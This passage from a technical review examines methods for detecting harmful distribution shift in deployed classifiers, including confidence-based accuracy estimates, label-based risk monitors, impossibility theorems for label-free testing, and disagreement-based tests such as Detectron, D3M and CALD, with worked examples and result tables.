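| CivilComments | In-distribution | 93.3% | 0.2% |

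Nearly three-quarters of the experiments on shifted FMoW data had an unacceptable loss, so a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been right almost 75% of the time. The real filter's higher score on shifted data therefore doesn't mean that those data are easier. The figures also imply that it withheld approval from roughly a quarter of the acceptable models. On RxRx1, a dataset of treated-cell images, accuracy on the shifted folds ranged from 2.3% to 40.0% across cell types, and these large differences made most verdicts easy.

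The 29,000 experiments provide less evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would, because they reuse 46 folds, many of which overlap. For example, one fold contains all European images from several years, and others contain the European images from a single year. The false clearance rates are also uncertain. For shifted RxRx1 data, the rate is 3.1%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.8 points.

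The choice of margin also matters. On the shifted FMoW folds, the filter often overestimated accuracy, and the overestimate tended to grow as accuracy fell, though more slowly than the loss itself. This kind of error is less of a problem with a margin of zero. If the estimates show only half of any real loss, a loss of eight points looks like four, which fails a test with a margin of zero but passes one with a margin of five. With the five-point margin, the filter would tolerate real losses of up to ten points. In a separate experiment with a five-point margin, Pouget and colleagues found that poor calibration on the new data raised the false clearance rate. The absence of false clearances for losses above three points may therefore not hold for larger margins.

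A poor choice of signals can make the problem much worse. When the test used only the standard deviation of the logits, 72.3% of its verdicts were correct on in-distribution data but 28.3% on shifted FMoW data, where it judged 81.2% of the unacceptable cases acceptable. Checking the verdicts only on in-distribution data would not have revealed this drop. Using only energy, a different summary of the logits, gave 91.9% correct verdicts on the shifted data, the same as using all 12 signals.

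### Estimating accuracy without a test

The filter adds a margin and a statistical test to an older approach, which estimates accuracy on unlabelled data. The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence, where confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class for each example. Another, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to labelled reference examples that resemble the candidate data. Leest and colleagues note that this kind of estimate usually assumes that the labelling rule p(y | x) hasn't changed.

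Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a widely used method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled reference examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new examples above that threshold. Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check builds on a confidence threshold of this kind.

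Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten reference images right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.55. The threshold can be 0.65, because two images must fall below it to match the two errors. If 70 of 100 new images have a confidence above 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

The estimate can be right even if the two images below the threshold aren't the two that the classifier got wrong, because an unsure but correct answer can offset a confident mistake. After a shift, these cases may no longer cancel out. Garg and colleagues describe an artificial task where ATC overestimates accuracy because a useful feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data. They also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

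In their experiments, ATC's estimates for FMoW were off by 2.7 points on average, compared with 12.8 for average confidence. Errors were much larger when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On four such image collections, the entropy-based version of ATC had average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points, while the other methods' average errors were all above 20 points.

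Some methods, such as Deng and Zheng's fitted line, learn the relation between shift and accuracy from labelled examples of other shifts. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many models and datasets so that it can adapt to a new model using a little labelled data. Garg and colleagues found that a relation learned from one type of shift may not hold for another. On one of the four image collections, they fitted a method based on changes in average confidence to labelled data with familiar kinds of object. This reduced its average error on unfamiliar kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without such fitting.

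ATC is no longer the most accurate method on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared it with newer methods on 18 groups of shifts in image classification. Their own method, FRAP, combines the classifier's probabilities with those from CLIP, a general model trained on images and their descriptions, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. COTT, the closest competitor, compares the classifier's probabilities with the class proportions in the reference data. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

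| Method | All 18 groups | FMoW | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ATC (entropy version) | 8.5 | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 |

ATC was still the best method on FMoW, while average confidence was far better than the other three on handwritten digits. The classifier also matters, since Garg and colleagues had measured an error of only 3.5 points for the same version of ATC on shifted digits with a different network. It is therefore hard to choose the right method for a new dataset in advance.

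*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than a method that compares predictions with the training data's class proportions. Most of that method's errors were below 10 points.

The lowest average error in the table, 6.5 points, is larger than a five-point margin. The average also doesn't show whether overestimates, which can cause false clearances, are more common than underestimates, which can cause false alarms.

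### Tracking risk with labels

If some true labels arrive after the model has made its predictions, a monitor doesn't have to rely on confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. The labels can arrive late or in batches. The user chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and a tolerance ε, which plays the same role as the margin. The test works as follows:

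1. Use labelled reference data to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the model's reference risk.
2. Each time new labels arrive, calculate a lower confidence bound L on its risk in use.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

The null hypothesis is that risk has not risen by more than ε, so the model stays in use until there is strong evidence of harm. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen value δ, however long monitoring continues. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including changes in the labelling rule, because the test uses labels to measure mistakes directly.

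An ordinary test can't give this guarantee if it is repeated as data arrive, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent batches, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated tests on one growing dataset are not independent, so this chance rises more slowly, but Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in a simulation that it still climbs well above the intended level. Making each test stricter fixes this but delays detecting real harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use *confidence sequences*, which are bounds designed to hold at all times simultaneously.

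In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the alterations tested, only moving and distorting the digits was consistently harmful, although it seems the mildest to a person. In another experiment, the model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the set didn't include the correct label. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

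The bounds make the test less likely to raise an alarm. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled reference points, U was about 2.5 points above the measured reference risk. With a tolerance of five points, the test raised an alarm only when L exceeded the measured reference risk by about 7.5 points, so a model whose risk had risen by slightly more than five points could stay in use indefinitely.

### Using fewer labels

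*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends this test to situations where labels are scarce but unlabelled data are plentiful. A second model, or the monitored model itself, supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled data. A small number of true labels then corrects the resulting bias:

estimated risk = η S(unlabelled) + T(labelled) − η S(labelled)

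Here S is the average loss according to the synthetic labels, T is the average loss according to the true ones, and η controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic labels give an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled data and 9% on the labelled data, where the true error rate is 14%. The estimated risk is then 10 + 14 − 9 = 15%. The filter's adjusted margin makes essentially the same correction when the labelled sample comes from the candidate data.

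The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the synthetic labels are, provided that the labelled and unlabelled data at each step come from the same distribution. The guarantee on false alarms therefore holds even if neither model is calibrated. The monitor sets η from earlier data so that it relies less on the synthetic labels when they are uninformative.

The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples per step and a δ of 0.25, which allows a false alarm in up to a quarter of monitoring runs. In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to the photographs that an image classifier received. In the second, they gave a language model questions it could not answer. The table shows the step at which the risk crossed the limit and the step at which each monitor raised its alarm.

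| Task | Risk crosses the limit | Alarm using true labels only | Alarm using both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Questions for a language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

Each step uses one true label, so the earlier alarms saved 40 labels (about 5%) for images and 30 (about 6%) for questions. The delay between crossing the limit and the alarm fell by 20% for images and 12% for questions. A better source of synthetic labels saves more. When GPT-4.1 supplied them for the question task, the average alarm came at step 450, saving about 80 labels. In the image experiment, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

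The benefit is limited partly because the correction turns a loss between 0 and 1 into an estimate between −η and 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence bounds. The method raises its alarm earlier only if the synthetic labels reduce the variation enough to offset this.

The test monitors the *running risk*, the average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 steps and then 25%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The running risk doesn't pass 10% until 333 steps after the change, and the alarm comes later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this problem by starting a new test at every step, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with time.

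Neither monitor limits false clearances, because neither raises an alarm when there are too few labels to prove harm. A user who wants the filter's stricter default can reverse the bounds and approve the model only when an upper bound on its new risk is below a lower bound on its reference risk plus the tolerance. This takes many more labelled points than the filter needs unlabelled ones. With measured accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 and a margin of 0.05, a single test at the 5% level would need about 590 labelled points in each dataset to approve the model, compared with about 140 points in the filter example. The filter needs fewer because its estimated probabilities vary less than actual right and wrong answers, but its standard error leaves out the error in those estimates on the new data.

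## What can be known about harm without labels

No test that uses only unlabelled candidate data can guarantee a correct verdict on every dataset. The argument has three premises:

1. The verdict depends only on the model, the reference data and the candidate inputs. The model's predictions, confidence and embeddings add nothing more, because they all follow from the model and the inputs.
2. Two candidate datasets can have the same inputs but different correct labels.
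3. The model can meet the performance criterion on one of these datasets and fail it on the other.

The test must then give both datasets the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

Suppose hospitals A and B have the same ten patches, and both require 88% accuracy. Patches 8 to 10 contain isolated tumour cells, which pathologists count as tumour (T) at hospital B but as normal (N) at hospital A.

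| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's prediction | T | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N | N |
| Correct label at hospital A | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| Correct label at hospital B | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | T | T | T |

The classifier is 90% accurate at hospital A and 60% accurate at hospital B. A test that clears the ten patches gives a false clearance at B, and a test that rejects them gives a false alarm at A. Randomising the verdict doesn't help, because if the test clears the patches with probability p, the chance of a false clearance at B is p and the chance of a false alarm at A is 1 − p, so the two can't both be below 50%. Using a million patches wouldn't help either if both hospitals had the same ones.

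A change in the labelling rule can therefore cause a false clearance with any label-free method described so far, because the candidate inputs may look just like the reference inputs.

The argument doesn't show how often a test will be wrong. If rules like hospital B's are rare, a test that clears such patches will usually be right. But a guarantee without labels needs an assumption that rules out one of the two labellings.

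### When the labelling rule stays the same

The most common assumption is that the labelling rule p(y | x) hasn't changed. Suppose the reference data contain plenty of labelled patches like each of the ten. Their labels then settle which labelling is correct, and the tester can calculate the accuracy on the candidate data:

M(Q) = Σ q(x) a(x)

Here q(x) is the share of candidate inputs of kind x, and a(x) is the model's accuracy on that kind in the reference data.

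Suppose instead that patches 8 to 10 come from a new scanner and resemble nothing in the reference data. The two labellings agree on the first seven patches, so both fit the reference data and an unchanged labelling rule, and accuracy could still be 60% or 90%. Assuming a fixed labelling rule therefore helps the test only on inputs that resemble the reference data.

The third premise fails if too few inputs have uncertain labels to change the verdict. When two labellings differ on a share s of the inputs, the model's accuracies under them differ by at most s. A model that scores 95% under one labelling therefore meets an 88% requirement under any other labelling that differs from the first on at most 7% of the inputs. A label-free test can give a guarantee if every labelling its assumptions allow leads to the same verdict.

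### The formal result

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their theorems are about learning a classifier for new data, not about testing an existing one. The learner receives labelled reference data and unlabelled candidate data, and has to produce a classifier that works on the candidate data. The theorems use a class H of possible classifiers and two quantities:

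- **d** compares the inputs. For any two classifiers in H, take the region where they disagree, and find the difference between the shares of reference and candidate inputs that fall in it. The largest such difference, doubled, is d.
- **λ** compares the labels. It is the lowest sum of reference error and candidate error that a single classifier in H can achieve.

One theorem assumes that the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Then for every ε > 0 there are a reference distribution and a distribution of candidate inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling rule has these properties:

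1. d is at most ε.
2. The rule is the same for the reference and candidate data.
3. With probability at least 1/2, the learner's classifier gets at least half of the candidate data wrong.

The same conclusion holds in the other theorem, which assumes λ ≤ ε instead of d ≤ ε and applies to classes that include thresholds on a line. An unchanged rule is therefore not enough, even when either the inputs are similar or some classifier does well on both datasets.

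The proof of the first theorem uses closely spaced points on a line. The reference data are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the candidate data are the even-numbered points. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of the two datasets, so d is tiny for threshold classifiers. Two possible rules fit the reference data perfectly, one that labels the even points 1 and another that labels them 0. Any classifier's error rates on the even points under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

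The same construction works for testing. A classifier that labels every point 0 classifies all the reference data correctly. Its accuracy on the candidate data is 100% under one rule and 0% under the other, and no label-free test can determine which rule applies.

Assuming an unchanged rule does not help here because no input occurs in both datasets. It also helps little if the overlap is very small. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the result would still hold if the missing points had a tiny probability in the reference distribution. For example, if one reference patch in a million comes from the new scanner, a sample of 10,000 patches has only a 1% chance of containing any from that scanner.

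Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data a learner needs can keep growing with the number of possible inputs, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. In some settings, however, most of that data can be unlabelled.

There is also a positive result. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for every classifier in H:

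|candidate error − reference error| ≤ λ + d

This bound guarantees that the model meets the criterion whenever the distance d ≤ δ − λ, where δ is the user's margin. If δ is 0.05 and λ is 0.02, the threshold for d is 0.03. The tester can estimate d from unlabelled data, but λ includes an error rate on the candidate data, so the tester has to assume a value for λ or collect labels. In the example with odd and even points, λ is close to 1 under the rule that makes the classifier fail, so the bound is useless.

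### Changes in the labelling rule in practice

The rule p(y | x) can change even if nobody redefines the labels. Suppose a model predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die within 14 days. A new treatment that the records don't mention can lower the risk for patients whose records are identical to those of earlier patients. Assuming a fixed rule is safer when the input contains nearly everything that determines the label, as a tissue image does if pathologists keep to one definition of tumour.

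It is hard to establish how often the rule linking inputs to labels changes between datasets. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Any set of labels is then consistent with an unchanged rule. Even someone with labels for both datasets has to assume that similar inputs should have similar labels before concluding that the rule has changed. A fall in accuracy isn't enough to show a change in the rule either, because new kinds of input can cause the same fall.

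*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* trained a model on hospital records of general internal medicine admissions from before 2018 to predict 14-day mortality. The model's performance fell little or not at all in each later half-year. Any change in the relationship between its inputs and mortality was either too small to do much damage or offset by other changes. A single set of records can't show how common this result is.

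A changed rule can also cause false alarms. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with identical reference data and identical candidate inputs, where training on reweighted data succeeds in one and fails completely in the other. The same tasks show that reweighting can fail to estimate accuracy. Suppose the reference inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have the label 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. The best threshold classifier labels everything above 0.97 as 0, and is wrong about only 1% of the reference data. All the candidate inputs lie between 0.99 and 1, where the classifier predicts 0 but the reference labels are all 1, so reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 0%. This is correct if the rule hasn't changed, but if the candidate labels are all 0, the true accuracy is 100%.

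A hospital can check for a different labelling rule without labelling any of its own slides. Its pathologists can label some of the old reference images, and the tester can compare their labels with the original ones. Pathologists who follow the same rule sometimes disagree too, so the tester needs to know how often the original pathologists disagreed with one another.

### What a few labels can do

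The first premise no longer holds once the tester has labels from the candidate dataset. Suppose the classifier is either 90% or 60% accurate on a large dataset, as at hospitals A and B, and the tester labels 20 patches chosen at random. If the tester clears the classifier whenever it gets at least 16 right, the decision will be wrong about 4% of the time when accuracy is 90%, and about 5% when it is 60%. These figures hold for every labelling rule and every kind of shift.

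Finer distinctions need many more labels. Telling 90% from 85% with the same reliability takes about 470.

### Disagreement as a warning

Without labels, the tester can still narrow down the plausible labelling rules. Disagreement tests do this by training new classifiers that fit the reference data about as well as the deployed model does, and treating their predictions as possible labels. If these classifiers can easily be made to disagree with the model on the candidate data, the correct labels there are uncertain. If they can't, the reference data seem to be enough to determine the labels.

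In the example with the new scanner, a second classifier could match the first on patches 1 to 7 and label patches 8 to 10 as tumour. This is a reason to doubt the first classifier on patches 8 to 10, but it doesn't show that the first classifier is wrong. Under hospital A's labels, it is right about all three patches.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) developed an early test of this kind, Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It works as follows:

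1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Reward it for getting the reference labels right and for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on a batch of candidate inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Train up to five classifiers in this way.
3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagreed.
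4. Repeat the procedure with 100 batches of unused reference data. Raise an alarm if the candidate's share is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

For a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1). Disagreeing on the whole batch therefore counts for less than classifying one more reference example correctly, which keeps the new classifiers accurate on the reference data. The comparison in step 4 is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree on almost any batch. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained for too long, disagreement approached 100% on both kinds of batch.

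They tested Detectron on three shifts that reduce accuracy: CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10), Camelyon17, and heart disease records from different hospitals. The table shows the share of 100 shifted batches for which one version of Detectron raised an alarm. This version measures how uncertain the classifiers' averaged predictions are instead of counting disagreements.

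| Dataset | Batch size | Detectron | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 98% |

Detectron's advantage was largest on the two medical datasets when it had only ten inputs to test. Disagreement was also somewhat related to the deployed classifier's mistakes. On the photographs, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs rose after each round, so the inputs set aside early were often ones it had misclassified.

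However, all three shifts were harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Detectron raises an alarm over a harmless one. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies only to batches from the reference distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that greater disagreement implies a change in the inputs, but they don't prove that it implies a drop in accuracy.

Detectron can also miss harm if the classifiers are too simple. Suppose they can draw only straight boundaries, and the reference data almost completely determine where the line goes. The new classifiers will then agree with the deployed one everywhere, even if the true boundary bends sharply among the candidate data.

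### An upper bound from the worst disagreement

Disagreement can also give an upper bound on the model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers as their rate of disagreement on the candidate data minus their rate on the reference data. If f is the model, h is another classifier and y\* is the true labelling, then:

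Δ(f, h) = disagreement on Q − disagreement on P

candidate error of f = reference error of f + Δ(f, y\*)

The second equation holds because a model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. Calculating Δ(f, y\*) requires candidate labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg instead look for the classifier h with the largest discrepancy and assume that the discrepancy for the true labels is no larger. They argue that this is reasonable because the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail. Under this assumption, the candidate error is at most the reference error plus the largest discrepancy, with a correction for the limited sample.

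Suppose the reference error is 7%, and the most damaging classifier the tester can find disagrees with the model on 2% of the reference data and 6% of the candidate data. Adding the 4-point discrepancy to the reference error gives a bound of 11%, before the sample correction. If that correction is at most one point, the model meets a 12% error limit. A bound above the limit would not settle whether the model meets it, since the true error may be much lower.

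The bound is reliable only if the search finds the most damaging classifier. If a better search found one that disagreed on 15% of the candidate data and still only 2% of the reference data, the bound would rise to 20%, and the earlier clearance would be unjustified. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the loss functions earlier work used for this search are inconsistent, meaning that minimising them perfectly, with unlimited data, can still fail to find the largest discrepancy. The resulting bound is then too low and may fall below the true error.

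### D3M's definition of deterioration

D3M, the hospital researchers' 2025 monitor, works without training new classifiers after deployment. It uses a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with reference batches. The monitor needs no access to the training data, which matters when the data are confidential patient records.

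*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* defines deterioration as any increase in the model's error after deployment. This is a relative criterion with a margin of zero, so a rise from 7.0% to 7.1% counts. Since D3M can't measure error, the paper also defines a version based on disagreement, in which deterioration occurs when some classifier has low error on the reference data but disagrees with the model more on the candidate data than on the reference data.

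If the labelling rule is unchanged and belongs to the class of classifiers under consideration, real deterioration always implies the second kind, because the true rule can serve as h. For the converse, the paper's lemma also requires the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at most κ and disagreement to increase by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error rate on the reference data.

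No real shift can meet this condition. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Disagreement between h and the model is one such event, so its rate can rise by at most κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε) unless κ and ε are both zero. The lemma therefore doesn't show that disagreement implies a rise in error.

D3M's limit on false alarms applies to shifts on which no accurate classifier disagrees with the model more than before. If the model is right about a new kind of input but another accurate classifier could disagree, the paper's second definition counts the shift as deterioration. An alarm would then be correct by that definition, but a user whose model is still accurate would consider it false.

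D3M can also miss harm, as the paper acknowledges. It compares the largest disagreement on the candidate data with the largest on the reference data, and these may come from different classifiers. One classifier may disagree more after the shift, but another may have already disagreed even more on the reference data. In that case, the chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many candidate inputs there are. This is less likely with a more accurate model, because fewer other classifiers fit the reference data equally well.

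With batches of 50, D3M detected 99% of the shifted Camelyon17 batches, 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and 69% of the heart disease batches. The heart disease rate had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. The paper presents these results as comparable with Detectron's, but D3M was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the rates listed for the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The comparison also omits the stronger version of Detectron.

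The hospital records contain a real but harmless shift, since the mortality model performed about as well in the later half-years as before. D3M raised few alarms over that period, while several other methods raised more. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

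### CALD

Nguyen and colleagues proposed the newest of these tests, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models, TabPFN and TabICL, take labelled rows and new rows together as input, and predict the missing labels without any training on the particular task. Training a second copy to disagree with the first would be prohibitively expensive, so CALD adjusts only the decoder, the last part of the network:

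1. Set aside some labelled reference examples, called the anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions on a batch of 128 candidate inputs.
3. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchor and disagreement with the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Measure the loss on the anchor.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 batches of reference data, starting from the original decoder each time. Raise an alarm if the candidate's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the reference losses.

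A low anchor loss is the warning sign, because the decoder can change its predictions on an unfamiliar batch with little effect on the anchor. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the predictions on the batch also worsens those on the anchor, so the loss stays high.

The main theorem states that the expected anchor loss is lower for shifted batches than for reference batches if the shift is extreme enough, meaning ε < γ/B. Here γ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on reference data, ε measures how much the model's internal features for the candidate inputs overlap with those for the anchor, and B is a constant that depends on the network and the data. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and the condition held on none of them. When they measured the conflict directly, it was weaker on shifted batches in nine of the ten benchmarks, as the theory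 predicts. The mechanism therefore seems to be real, even though the theorem doesn't cover these shifts.

CALD limits false alarms only for batches whose inputs come from the reference distribution. With 50 reference batches and a 5% level, the false alarm rate is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. If a hospital changes only its labelling rule, its inputs still come from the reference distribution, so CALD raises an alarm at most about 7% of the time, even if the model is now wrong about most patients. Nguyen and colleagues state that such changes are outside the method's scope.

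### Results on harmless shifts

CALD's evaluation covers seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, both models, and 15 other detection methods. Most earlier tests of disagreement methods included few harmless shifts or none. The table gives the share of trials in which CALD was correct, meaning that it raised an alarm for a harmful shift or raised none for a harmless one.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Counted as | Correct with TabPFN | Correct with TabICL |
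|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | Harmless | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | Harmless | 92% | 87% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | Harmless | 0% | 76% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | Harmless | 98% | 42% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | Harmless | 2% | 0% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | Harmless | 27% | 97% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | Harmful | 100% | 99% |
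| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | Harmful | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | Harmful | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | Harmful | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | Harmful | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | −27.9 | Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | Harmful | 100% | 100% |

With TabICL, CALD detected nearly every harmful shift except heart disease, but it was right about harmless shifts only 57% of the time on average. It almost always raised a false alarm on Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy had risen. With TabPFN, it missed most of the harmful batches from Camelyon17 and Waterbirds. Nguyen and colleagues often summarise the results using the better of the two models for each dataset, but a tester without candidate labels can't know which model is better.

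They conclude that CALD best balances performance on harmful and harmless shifts of the methods they compared. Its lead over the simplest method, which uses the model's highest class probability, depends heavily on one dataset, Adult Income. On harmful shifts, CALD with TabICL and the simple method were both correct 95% of the time on average. On harmless shifts, CALD averaged 57% and the simple method 45%. Without Adult Income, where CALD was always right and the simple method always wrong, CALD averaged 50% on harmless shifts and the simple method 52%.

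The researchers also chose the learning rates in these experiments using data they knew had shifted, which a tester would not have. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection and kept false alarms on unshifted data near the theoretical limit.

Nguyen and colleagues classed a shift as harmful if it caused a drop of more than 4.8 points. That limit is the smallest drop that a statistical bound can distinguish from chance with 1,280 data points (√(ln 20 / 1,280)). It wasn't based on a user's requirement. With ten times as many data points, the limit would be about 1.5 points, and four of the harmless shifts, including Bank Marketing, would count as harmful. CALD's alarms on Bank Marketing would then count as correct, although neither the model nor the data had changed. They would also be correct for a user who could tolerate a drop of at most three points.

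Some false alarms would remain under any definition of harm, because CALD's anchor loss responds to changes in any of the inputs, including those the model gets right. In a simulation, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs parallel to the boundary between two classes, which did no harm. CALD's detection was close to chance at 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1. The researchers suggest adding a second signal that estimates whether the shift has moved data towards inputs the model gets wrong.
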